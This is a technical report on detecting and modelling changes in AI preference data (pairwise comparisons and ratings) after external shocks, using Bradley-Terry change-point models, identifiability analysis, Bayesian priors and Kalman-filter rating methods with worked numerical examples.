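# Change-point and state-space models for preference data disrupted by external shocks

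## Comparisons and ratings over time, and the four things that can change them

Preference data record people's judgments. A rater reads two replies from an AI system and picks the better one, or reads a single reply and grades it. Developers of large language models collect thousands of these judgments and train on them, often by first training a reward model to predict which reply a rater would pick, then using its predictions to guide the language model's training. Collection can take months, during which raters may change their minds or the developer may bring in different raters, but the usual training methods assume that preferences stay fixed.

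Statisticians use change-point methods to find times when the parameters of the model behind the data change abruptly. They use state-space models to estimate a hidden quantity that changes over time and is observed only through noisy data. In preference data, a shock is an event outside the data collection that may change what raters prefer. The practical questions are usually whether preferences changed after the shock, by how much, and whether the shock caused the change.

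### A jump of ten points

In an invented example, a company shows raters a question with two replies, one cautious and one direct, and each rater must pick one. The company collects 400 comparisons a week for 40 weeks. Raters pick the cautious reply 50% of the time in the first 20 weeks and 60% of the time from week 21 onwards. We assume for now that the kinds of questions and replies stay the same throughout.

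Real weekly shares would scatter around those two values, so chance is the thing to dispose of before any other explanation. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of a share $p$ from $n$ comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points. Ten points is four standard errors. With a true share of 50%, a week at 60% or above would turn up less than once in 20,000 weeks, and here there are twenty of them in a row.

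The comparisons are probably not independent, though. Suppose the 400 comparisons come from 20 raters who each make 20, and that two judgments by the same rater correlate at 0.1 because some raters prefer cautious responses. The variance then grows by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, and the standard error rises to about 4.3 points. A single week at 60% would then be less surprising. Twenty weeks at 60% would still be surprising unless different raters made the comparisons in those weeks, in which case the change of raters, rather than chance, would explain the result.

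The standard way to turn such shares into a measure of preference is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Each item $i$ has a score $u_i$, and the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}.$$

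Solving for the scores gives $u_i - u_j = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the choice. A share of 50% gives $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, so the two kinds of reply have equal scores in the first 20 weeks. A share of 60% gives $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. The weekly standard error on this scale is about 0.1, so the jump is again four times as large. Log-odds have an advantage over percentage points near the ends of the range, where the same increase of 0.405 that takes a share from 50% to 60% takes a share of 90% only to about 93%.

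The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. The rise of 0.405 may mean that raters came to value caution more or directness less, and we can't determine which from comparisons between these two replies. A reward model uses the same equation, as Fang and colleagues note, but it computes the score from features of the reply, while the classical model gives each item its own number.

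### Why ratings move for more reasons

The company could instead have asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each reply separately. An answer of that kind depends on the reply and also on where the rater draws the line. In the model of Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, a rater approves of an item exactly when its score exceeds that rater's own threshold, so a lenient rater is one with a low threshold and a strict rater one with a high threshold. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, write the two kinds of judgment as one equation: a comparison sets the item against another item, a rating sets it against a hidden threshold, and the two may differ in how noisy they are. In Bradley-Terry form, with $c$ for the threshold,

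$$P(\text{thumbs-up for } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - c)}}.$$

A five-grade scale has four such boundaries in place of one.

If every rater becomes stricter by 0.405 and nothing else changes, two replies that started at the threshold, with 50% approval, both fall to 40%. A chart of ratings would show a drop of ten percentage points in week 21. Comparisons between the two replies would stay at 50%, because the threshold cancels out when the same rater judges both. Unlike comparisons, ratings also reflect how much raters like the two replies overall, but the analyst cannot separate a change in overall liking from a change in leniency without further information.

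The unknown thresholds also increase the amount of data needed. Villemaud and colleagues proved that a near-perfect ranking of $n$ items from yes-or-no ratings takes on the order of $n^2$ users, compared with about $n \log n$ well-chosen comparisons, even when all users agree on the true order and make no mistakes.

Thresholds probably don't explain the whole difference between ratings and comparisons. If they did, a careful rater's grades might tie two replies but would never reverse the order the same rater gives them side by side. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared grades that annotators gave to replies one at a time with grades from 1 to 7 that they gave to replies in pairs. The two sets were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities of a reply in the two settings. A team that switches from single grades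 to pairs halfway through a project can therefore cause a jump in its own data. Comparisons also depend on thresholds when the form offers "slightly better" and "about the same" as answers, since raters differ in how large a difference they call slight. The invented company avoids this by forcing a choice.

### Shift, drift, turnover and rater noise

Forced choices leave four explanations for the move from 50% to 60%, and they call for different things from whoever trains on the data.

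A **shift** is an abrupt change in the preferences themselves, lasting or temporary. The same people, asked the same question with the same care, now want more caution. If the shift lasts, the 8,000 comparisons from the first 20 weeks describe an outdated preference, and pooling all 16,000 gives a cautious share of 55%, or 0.20 in log-odds, which doesn't match the true share in any week. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that a training method that assumes fixed preferences treats such a change as label errors and gives outdated answers the same weight as current ones. If the shift is temporary, however, it would be a mistake to discard the old data.

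**Drift** is a change made of many small steps over a long time. The jump in the invented series falls between two weeks, which seems to exclude drift, but drift can be harder to rule out in real series. A rise of one point a week for ten weeks also ends at 60%, and each step is far smaller than the sampling error of the difference between two neighbouring weeks, which is 3.5 points. A pause in collection can hide the rise and leave only its start and end. Under drift, no date separates good data from stale data. Answers gradually become less useful as they age, and the developer will need to update whatever it trains today.

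People's choices seem to change over short periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, 60 times per session. They analysed the answers of the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

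**Turnover** is a change in who the raters are, or in how much each of them contributes. Suppose one group of raters picks the cautious reply 40% of the time and another group picks it 70% of the time. If the first group supplies two thirds of the comparisons, the overall share is 50%. If the proportions swap, the share rises to 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The data from before and after the swap accurately reflect the people who produced them, so the developer has to decide whose preferences the system should follow. Son and colleagues list changes in the demographics of the people asked as a cause of preference change. This is reasonable if only the total matters, but it groups turnover with people changing their minds, and the two have different remedies.

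Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. On the 2,885 items where both pairs agreed internally, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Many of these reversals cancelled out, so across the six language models in the dataset, replacing one pool with the other moved a model's overall win rate by only 1.9 points (one standard deviation), and by 2.8 at most. For turnover to cause a ten-point shift, the groups would therefore have to differ more sharply than these did. They might well differ that much on caution versus directness, because that comparison isolates one disagreement on which people plausibly divide, while an overall win rate averages over every kind.

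**Rater noise** is variation in answers that does not reflect preference, such as slips, guessing and inattention. There is a lot of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and chance alone would give 50%. Participants in the kidney study were more consistent, changing their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in PRISM, a public collection of rated conversations, where the same annotator had given identical content different scores. It classed 57% of them as non-attitudes, where the content gave no basis for a stable preference, and only one case, about 2%, as a real change of preference.

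Random guessing cannot easily produce the company's jump from 50% to 60%. It pulls a share towards 50%, so if people had preferred caution 60% of the time all along, every answer in the first 20 weeks would have to have been a guess. Careless answers that favour one side can produce the jump more easily. If the cautious reply always appears on the left and, from week 21, one answer in five comes from someone who clicks the left-hand reply without reading, the share becomes $0.8 \times 50\% + 20\% = 60\%$, although the real preference is still 50%. A developer who mistook this for a change in preference would discard the accurate earlier data and train on the distorted later data.

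*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress or distressing material could push many raters' answers in the same direction for as long as the conditions last. Under this report's definitions, this would be rater noise, because it comes from the raters' working conditions and not from the replies. But it would look like a shift, because averaging over more raters would not remove it. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but does not measure the size of the effect.

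### Scores that move and scores that jump

Models for comparisons over time come in two families. In one, scores change gradually. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) describes this family for sport. Each player has a hidden skill whose next value depends on its present value and some random movement, and match results are noisy observations of that skill. The Elo and Glicko chess ratings belong to the same line of work.

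In the other family of models, scores stay constant between jumps. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, divide the series into segments, fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each, and add a penalty for every additional segment to avoid treating every small fluctuation as a jump. On the company's data, a gradual model would tend to spread the rise over several weeks around week 21, while a jump model would give a date for it.

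Explaining a change is harder than dating it. A change point is a time at which the parameters of the model for the data change abruptly, whatever the cause. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) describes how a new instrument or a relocated weather station can shift the recorded mean even when the climate has not changed. *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization* (2024) gives a formal example in which the expected outcome for given inputs changes although the mechanism that links them stays fixed. Similarly, when the company's raters turn over, the relation between the kind of reply and the choice changes even though each group of raters chooses exactly as before.

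Climate science calls the two tasks detection and attribution. ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, taken from the sixth assessment report of the UN's climate panel, defines detection as demonstrating that a system has changed, without giving reasons, and attribution as identifying the causes. Change-point methods do detection. For the company, a real shift to 60% and a swap between groups at 40% and 70% imply the same probability for every weekly total, so no method that uses only the totals can distinguish the two explanations. Collecting 4,000 comparisons a week would cut the sampling error to 0.8 points but would not solve this problem, which requires other records, such as who gave each answer.

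Following the same people over time rules out turnover as a cause of change, but other causes remain possible. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went by. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which fit the choices. The participants may have been tired, in which case a developer should disregard the later answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are the ones to train on.

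## What to record, and what cannot be separated without it

To see what the company needs to record besides weekly totals, it helps to write down everything that can move a single answer. When rater $r$ compares replies $i$ and $j$ in week $t$, let the log-odds of choosing $i$ be

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \gamma_{rt}\,\big[\,u_i(t) - u_j(t) + b_r\,z_{ij} + v\,x_{ij}\,\big].$$

The scores $u_i(t)$ are Bradley-Terry scores that can change from week to week. The term $b_r$ measures the rater's preference for caution relative to the average rater, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ is the cautious reply, −1 if $j$ is, and 0 if the two are alike. The last term covers the effects of the interface and the prompt. If $x_{ij}$ is 1 when $i$ appears on the left and −1 when it appears on the right, then $v$ measures the bias towards the reply on the left. A medical question that makes caution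 more attractive gets a term of the same form. The sensitivity $\gamma_{rt}$ multiplies all these terms and falls as noise rises. A rater with a sensitivity of 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and a rater with a sensitivity of 0 guesses.

A shift is a jump in $u_i(t) - u_j(t)$, and drift is a slow change in it. Turnover changes which raters' leanings $b_r$ enter the weekly average, and rater noise changes $\gamma_{rt}$.

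The sensitivity comes from Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), who assume in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* that a rater forms a noisy impression of each item and picks the one that seems better. They contrast this with an earlier model, CrowdBT, in which each rater's answers flip at a fixed rate however easy the pair is. The two models can match on a close pair but differ on an easy one. Halving the sensitivity lowers a 60% preference to 55%, and so does flipping a quarter of the answers. But a 95% preference falls to 81% with half the sensitivity and to about 73% with the flips. Neither model fits a rater who clicks the left-hand reply without reading, because that rater has almost no sensitivity to content and a very strong pull to one side. Modeling such raters requires a separate position effect $v$ for each of them.

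### The records behind each term

A term is identifiable if its different values imply different probabilities for the data. Identifying movement in the scores requires timestamps, which should record when each answer was given. If a vendor delivers answers in monthly batches and the company dates them by when they arrive, a jump in week 21 can appear several weeks late.

Rater identifiers are necessary but not sufficient for estimating a rater's leaning and sensitivity. In the invented example, every comparison sets a cautious reply against a direct one, so each rater's choices give only one log-odds, which combines leaning and sensitivity. A rater who picks the cautious reply 55% of the time may lean slightly towards caution and answer carefully, or lean strongly towards it and answer carelessly. Pairs of varying difficulty separate the two, provided the leaning has a simple form such as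 $b_r z_{ij}$. If every rater could have a separate leaning for every item, sensitivity would be impossible to estimate.

Without the leaning, a model can also misclassify raters with different preferences as adversarial. Jin and colleagues use negative sensitivities to represent adversarial raters, who reverse the true order. Suppose most raters prefer caution and one group picks the more cautious response 40% of the time. A model with common scores and no leanings would classify that group as adversarial, although its members may just prefer directness.

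Characteristics such as age or country can help explain a rater's leanings, but only if their effect differs between items. An effect that increases a rater's liking for both replies equally cancels out in the comparison. Schauberger and Tutz (2017), in *BTLLasso*, offer a common framework for adding such variables to comparison models. The CRAN entry for their software, *BTLLasso* (2025), distinguishes variables that belong to the rater, the item, and the combination of the two.

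Repeated anchor items show whether the judging has changed, because the items themselves stay the same. Raters who work both before and after the event have the same $b_r$ in both periods, so it cancels out of their before-and-after difference.

Estimating position effects requires a record of where each reply appeared on the screen, and the placement must vary. Fang and colleagues report that effects of this kind are identifiable when conditions vary enough between comparisons, and that this guarantee fails when each item always has the same condition. If the cautious reply is always on the left, only the sum of its score and the effect of being on the left can be estimated. Random placement separates the two. For example, if raters pick the cautious reply 65% of the time when it is on the left and 55% when it is on the right, the log-odds are 0.62 and 0.20. The preference is their average,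 0.41, and the position effect is half their difference, 0.21.

### Constants and scales

Even complete records cannot separate some effects. For example, comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, which can differ each week when scores vary over time. If a news story makes people like every AI reply less by the same amount, the comparisons will not show it.

The convention that fixes the constant can also mislead. Suppose cautious, direct and humorous replies all start with a score of 0, then directness loses 0.6 and the other two stay the same. If the analyst makes the scores sum to zero each week, the plot shows directness falling by 0.4 and the other two rising by 0.2 each. Only the 0.6 gap between directness and the others is real, but an analyst who reads each line on its own would report that people had come to like caution more.

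Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that no amount of preference data can separate two reward functions that imply the same preferences. They add that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. A developer who only wants to know which reply people prefer can therefore ignore the constant, but one who wants to know whether users are becoming unhappy with the product needs ratings or some other measure of overall approval.

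Sensitivity and the spread of scores have a similar problem, because they enter only as a product. Halving every sensitivity and doubling everything inside the bracket gives the same probabilities. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, make the scores average zero and, optionally, the sensitivities average one. This is harmless within a single period, because raters' sensitivities relative to each other don't change. But if an analyst does this separately for each week, a week when everyone is tired will look like one when all the scores moved closer together.

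Suppose a preference for caution falls from 60% to 55%. The log-odds halve, either because people care half as much about the difference or because they answer with half the sensitivity. With several pairs, a loss of sensitivity shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor, while most changes of preference do not. The analyst must still assume that preferences did not weaken uniformly. Anchor pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer and a garbled one, make that assumption easier to defend.

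The scale does not affect which reply scores highest, but it can affect training. Developers often balance the reward against a penalty for straying from the original language model, and doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty.

### Time, arrival and experience

Raters join on different dates and gain experience as they work. The calendar week equals the week a rater joined plus the number of weeks since then, so any two of these determine the third. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem, because a person's year of birth (cohort) plus their age equals the current year (period).

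Suppose that each rater's log-odds of choosing caution rise by 0.02 a week, and that each week's newcomers start 0.01 more cautious than the previous week's. Write $\tau$, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ for the steady weekly effects of calendar time, arrival date and experience. The two observations give

$$\tau + \epsilon = 0.02, \qquad \tau + \alpha = 0.01,$$

which is two equations for three unknowns. If experience has no effect, opinion is moving towards caution by 0.02 a week and later recruits are inherently less cautious. If calendar time has no effect, there is no drift at all, and raters become more cautious through practice while the company happens to recruit more cautious people. Following the same raters for longer does not help, because a person's arrival date is fixed and their experience increases in step with the calendar. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023)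 gives the general form: raise the age and cohort slopes by any amount, lower the period slope by the same amount, and the changes cancel completely.

*Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (Gelman, 2008) illustrates this with American party identification. Gelman adds three trends: everyone moves 1% a year towards the Democrats, people move 1% a year towards the Republicans as they age, and each successive cohort starts 1% more Republican. The three sum to zero, so no data can reveal them. Gelman argues that this combination makes little political sense, so some constraints are more reasonable than others, but that no automatic procedure can choose between them.

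A careless constraint can create a large false drift. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) describes the common practice of giving two neighbouring groups the same effect, such as the first two age groups, and warns that such choices need theoretical grounds because they change the coefficients. For raters, the equivalent would be to assume that the first and second weeks on the job have the same effect, but people are still learning the task in those weeks. If raters become 0.05 more cautious in log-odds between those two weeks and then level off, the constraint tilts all three slopes and produces a drift towards caution of 0.05 a week. Over 40 weeks this adds up to almost 2, enough to move a share from 50% to nearly 88%.

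It is safer to assume only the direction of the effects. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes that exclusion rises with age, falls over time and is lower in later-born cohorts, then reports the largest and smallest slopes that these assumptions allow. If the company assumes that none of its three effects makes raters less cautious, $\tau$ must lie between 0 and 0.01. The drift over 40 weeks would then be between 0 and 0.4, and the upper limit is as large as the company's whole jump.

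The problem affects only straight-line trends. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* notes that the non-linear parts of the three effects are easy to separate, and a jump is not linear. If raters who started on many different dates all show a jump in week 21, no combination of linear trends can explain it. The start dates must be staggered because, if everyone started in week 1, week 21 would also be everyone's twenty-first week on the job, and a bonus or fatigue that sets in after 20 weeks would coincide with the event.

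*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that age, period and cohort do not have independent effects that add up, and that a cohort effect is a period affecting people of different ages differently. This seems a sensible way to think about an event, which might affect newcomers more than raters who have long worked to a set of guidelines, and the company should let the size of the jump vary with experience. But this definition rules out a separate effect of when raters joined, and the data cannot show whether there is one.

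### When every rater is replaced at once

Suppose the old raters finish at the end of week 20, the event happens over the weekend, and an entirely new group starts on Monday. The jump is then roughly the sum of two unknowns,

$$0.405 = \Delta + (\bar b_{\text{new}} - \bar b_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift and the bracket is the difference between the groups' average leanings. Setting the average leaning to zero in each group attributes the whole jump to the event. Holding the scores constant attributes all of it to the new raters. Both models fit every answer equally well, as does one in which the event made people *less* cautious and the new group leans strongly the other way. The same applies if the company redesigns its interface or replaces all its prompts that weekend.

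Even a few continuing raters help a lot. If five of the original twenty stay on, at 20 comparisons a week each, they contribute 2,000 comparisons before the event and 2,000 after it. The standard error of their before-and-after difference is about 1.6 points, so a ten-point jump would be obvious. That jump would describe only the raters who stayed, who may react differently from those who left.

### Keeping the comparisons connected

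In a comparison graph, each item is a point, and a line joins any two items that raters have compared. The usual conventions fix the scores only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of comparisons leads from every item to every other. If raters in some week compare medical replies only with medical ones and legal replies only with legal ones, adding a constant to every score in one group leaves the fit unchanged, so that week's data cannot show a change in how people value one group against the other. A model that carries scores over from neighbouring weeks can fill the gap, but only by relying on its assumptions about how scores move.

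Retiring an item can shift the scores of the remaining items even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose three items have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the weakest is retired. If the analyst makes the remaining scores sum to zero, they become 0.5 and −0.5. Both have fallen by half a point, and a change-point method applied to the scores would find a change on the day of the retirement. If all the items are replaced that day, nothing connects the old scale to the new one. The remedy is to keep some anchor items throughout and to compare new items with old ones before the old ones are retired. The analyst can then express scores relative to the anchors, assuming the anchors' own value is stable.

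A connected comparison graph can still make change points hard to detect. Li and colleagues guarantee that their method finds the change points if the time between changes, multiplied by the squared size of the jump, exceeds a threshold that is higher for graphs that are easier to cut in two. For ten items, the threshold is about 20 times as high when raters compare every item only with a single anchor as when they compare all possible pairs. It is about 460 times as high when the items form a chain, each compared only with its neighbours. These are conditions for a guarantee, so the differences in practice may be smaller, but a shared anchor is clearly a better way to reduce the number of comparisons than a chain.

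If an item wins all its comparisons in a week, its score also has no finite best estimate, because the fit keeps improving as the score rises. This is likely when periods are short and comparisons are few, which is one reason to avoid fitting each week separately.

### What a prior can hide

Bayesian models combine the data with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before considering the data. They return an estimate for every quantity, even those the data cannot identify.

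Suppose all the raters changed on the weekend of the event, and both the shift and the difference between the old and new raters have normal priors centred on zero. If the prior standard deviation is 1 for the shift and 0.2 for the rater difference, the estimated shift is 0.39. If the two priors are swapped, the estimated shift is 0.02. The posterior standard deviation is 0.2 in both cases, so each estimate looks reasonably precise, and the fit to the data is identical.

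The first pair of priors could easily arise without anyone choosing it. A standard hierarchical model treats all raters as draws from one population, though a company that has just changed vendors has little reason to believe that its old and new raters are. If individual leanings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the averages of two groups of twenty drawn from one population will typically differ by about 0.2, so the model attributes nearly all of the jump to the event.

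Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, examines a model for forecasting US presidential elections that has the same structure on a larger scale. Each poll's result depends only on the sum of true support for the Democratic candidate and a bias. The bias has parts for the pollster, for telephone or internet polling, for the population sampled, and for changes over time in which party's supporters respond. That last part could easily be mistaken for a change in support, but it applies only to polls that do not adjust for party, so the adjusted polls provide some information about it, much as anchor items would. Separating the other parts of the bias from support depends more on the priors.

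Cademartori then looked at herding, where pollsters move their published figures towards the consensus. The final polls of the campaign were closer together than the original model could account for, so he added two unknowns, how far each pollster moved and the target each moved towards. In the fitted model, more herding went with less varied targets. When he tightened the prior on the targets to make them resemble recent polls, the estimated amount of herding also increased, though its own prior had not changed. The p-value for a check of whether the model could reproduce the narrow spread of the polls rose from 0.05 to nearly 0.3. Cademartori reasonably presents the change as an improvement in the model. But the estimate of herding depended on an assumption about the targets, and a good fit would not have revealed that.

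Priors meant to be neutral can still bias the estimates. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* demonstrates bias from Bayesian regularization, and Gelman notes that independent priors can give a different answer when the analyst rewrites the same model in other parameters. A simple test is to double the width of the priors and refit. In the example with the replaced raters, this doubles the posterior standard deviation of the shift from 0.2 to 0.4, whereas the standard deviation would have hardly changed if the data had identified the shift.

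A poorly identified model can still help in planning. Cademartori used one to simulate future data and test whether a fixed budget was better spent on more measurements from groups already sampled or on sampling new groups. Each option did better in one of the three datasets, and they tied in the third. The company could use the same method to decide whether to invite former raters back or collect more data from the new ones.

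### What each design can exclude

The designs below all include timestamps and an interface log. If the log shows that the interface changed on the date of the event, none of these designs can rule out the interface as the cause of a shift in preferences unless some comparisons kept the old interface.

| Design | Explanations for the jump it can exclude | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | Chance, if answers are independent; slow drift, if collection never paused | Turnover, rater noise, changed replies or prompts, a shift |
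| Identifiers only | Also chance when answers by the same rater are correlated; turnover, if the same raters contributed in the same proportions throughout | Rater noise, changed replies or prompts, a shift; turnover, if the raters changed |
| Identifiers plus anchors | Also changed replies or prompts; a general loss of sensitivity, if some anchor pairs have an obvious winner | Noise that favours one side, a shift; turnover, if no rater worked on both sides |
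| Panel spanning the event, with anchors | Also turnover, among the panel members | Noise that favours one side, a shift; effects of experience, if the panel all started together |

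## Fitting gradual change with time-varying Bradley-Terry models

Fitting each week separately is unreliable when there are few comparisons, so time-varying models also use data from neighbouring weeks, on the assumption that scores in nearby weeks are similar. To see how these models behave when that assumption fails, suppose that the company's raters, interface and prompts stay the same for all 40 weeks, so that only the scores can change.

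### Scores on a random walk

The commonest state-space model lets each score take a random walk. Between times $t$ and $t'$, the score of item $i$ changes by a normally distributed step,

$$u_i(t') = u_i(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N\big(0,\ \tau^2 (t'-t)\big),$$

and raters' choices depend on the current scores through the Bradley-Terry formula, whose curve is called the logistic function. The variance of the step is proportional to the time elapsed, so the model copes with irregular collection. Duffield and colleagues point out that setting $\tau = 0$ recovers the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, use a slightly more general form in which each score is also multiplied by a factor $\beta$ at every step. A $\beta$ below 1 pulls scores back towards zero when there are no new data, but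 most of the earlier work they cite sets it to 1.

The company's data show only the gap between the scores of the cautious and direct replies. Both scores move, so the gap's weekly step has variance $q = 2\tau^2$, set here to 0.0004. The typical weekly step is then 0.02 in log-odds, or half a percentage point, and the typical movement over 40 weeks is about three points. Under this model, a one-week jump of 0.405 is 20 standard deviations.

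### One step of the filter

Filtering means estimating the current gap from the data so far. The Kalman filter does this with two numbers, an estimate $m$ and its variance $P$, which it updates each week. The new data are the week's log-odds $y$, with sampling variance

$$r = \frac{1}{400 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.01.$$

First, predict. The random walk is as likely to go up as down, so the estimate stays where it is, but the variance grows to $\bar P = P + q$. Second, compare the prediction with the data. The prediction error is $e = y - m$, and its variance is $S = \bar P + r$, because both the prediction and the week's data are uncertain. Third, update:

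$$K = \frac{\bar P}{\bar P + r}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + K e, \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)\,\bar P.$$

The gain $K$ is the fraction of the prediction error that is added to the old estimate to get the new one. It is close to 1 when the old estimate is much less certain than the week's data, and close to 0 when it is much more certain.

After a few months of regular collection, the variance lost in each update equals the variance added by the random walk. The predicted variance then solves $\bar P^2 - q\bar P - qr = 0$, which gives

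$$\bar P = \frac{0.0004 + \sqrt{0.0004^2 + 4 \times 0.0004 \times 0.01}}{2} = 0.00221, \qquad K = \frac{0.00221}{0.01221} = 0.181.$$

The estimate is now a weighted average of all the weeks, with 18% of the weight on the latest week, 15% on the one before, 12% on the one before that, and so on. If the company collects no data for nine weeks, the random walk adds ten weeks' variance before the next data arrive, and the weight on that new week rises to 37%.

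### The lag after a jump

Suppose the estimate is 0 at the end of week 20 and the true gap then jumps to 0.405. Ignoring sampling noise, the first update moves the estimate to $0.181 \times 0.405 = 0.073$, a share of 51.8%. Each later update closes 18.1% of the remaining difference, so a fraction $0.819^n$ of the original difference remains after $n$ weeks. The estimate covers half the distance in $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.819 = 3.5$ weeks and 90% of it in 11.5 weeks. A chart of the estimates would therefore show a preference for caution building up over about three months, even though the change happened over a weekend.

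The obvious remedy is to increase the random-walk variance. The table shows the effect of making it 10 and 100 times as large.

| Weekly random-walk variance | Gain | Weeks to cover half the jump | Weeks to cover 90% | Typical error while preferences are constant | First prediction error after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.18 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 0.8 points | 3.7 standard deviations |
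| 0.004 | 0.46 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 points | 3.0 standard deviations |
| 0.04 | 0.83 | Under 1 | 1.3 | 2.1 points | 1.7 standard deviations |

With the largest variance, the lag nearly disappears, but the estimates are almost as noisy as the raw weekly shares, whose standard error is 2.5 points. The filter quickly follows every movement in the data, including both the jump and the sampling noise in the 39 weeks when nothing changed. The last column shows that the jump also no longer stands out as unusual, because a model with a large variance allows for big weekly movements.

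Analysts often choose the variance by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that best predicts each week from the weeks before. On the company's whole series, this gives about 0.004. No week has movement of that size, because the gap is constant for 20 weeks, jumps once and is constant again. The fitted variance is in effect the squared jump averaged over the 39 steps between weeks. Estimating the variance only from data before the event would be better, if there is enough of it.

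If the analyst knows the date of the event, they can raise the variance for that week alone. Adding 0.16 in week 21 allows for a jump of around 0.4 in either direction. The gain that week becomes 0.94, the estimate moves to 0.38 at once, and the variance stays low in every other week. Heavy-tailed steps, which are usually small but occasionally very large, serve a similar purpose when the date is unknown.

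Szczecinski and Tihon simulated a similar case. They had 20 players compete for 100 days, replaced five of them after day 40 with newcomers of unrelated skill, and averaged the results over 5,000 runs. The algorithms were given the date of the switch and the identity of the newcomers, and reset the newcomers' estimates. Algorithms with a variance for each player could then learn quickly about the newcomers without disturbing the other players' estimates. For algorithms with a single fixed step size, a larger step sped up recovery from the switch but made later predictions worse.

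### Smoothing spreads the jump in both directions

The filter's estimate for week 15 uses only data from weeks 1 to 15. Once the project is over, the analyst can improve the estimate with data from weeks 16 to 40, which is called smoothing. The Kalman smoother starts from the last week's filtered estimate and works backwards, correcting each week's estimate using the following week's. Smoothing reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.043 to 0.032 in the middle of the company's series.

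For a steady random-walk model, the smoothed estimate for a given week is a weighted average in which the weights are multiplied by 0.819 for each week of distance in either direction. Estimates for weeks before the event therefore include data from after it. The smoothed share is 54.5% in week 20 and 55.5% in week 21, and it has already made a tenth of its rise by week 13, eight weeks before the jump.

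The early rise in the smoothed curve comes entirely from the smoother, but on a plot it looks as if opinion started to move well before the event. Readers might infer that the trend led to the event or that people anticipated it, and the data support neither inference. Filtered estimates are safer for this purpose because they use only data up to each date, although they lag behind the change. Another option is to smooth the periods before and after the event separately, if the analyst has an independent reason to split the data at that date.

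### Elo and Glicko as simplified filters

The Kalman filter is exact when the steps and the observations are both normally distributed. The observed log-odds from a week of 400 comparisons are close enough to normal when the win rate is near 50%. But a single comparison has only two outcomes, and the observed log-odds are infinite in a small batch where one item wins every time. The extended Kalman filter handles such data by using the individual outcomes instead of their log-odds. It approximates the logistic log-likelihood with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the predicted scores, which keeps the distribution of the scores normal.

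In Szczecinski and Tihon's derivation, once they ignore correlations between the errors in different scores, the update after comparing $i$ with $j$ is

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \frac{v_i\,(y-p)}{1 + p(1-p)(v_i+v_j)},$$

with the opposite change for $j$. Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the predicted variances of the two scores, $p$ is the predicted probability that $i$ wins, and $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not.

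The chess rating systems are simplifications of this update. Glicko keeps a separate variance for each player. As *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) describes it, Glicko divides time into rating periods, treats skill as constant within each, and adds a fixed amount to every variance from one period to the next, as a random walk implies. Its steps are slightly larger than those of the filter above, but Szczecinski and Tihon could hardly distinguish the two in their simulations. Elo drops the variances altogether and uses a fixed step size,

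$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\,(y-p).$$

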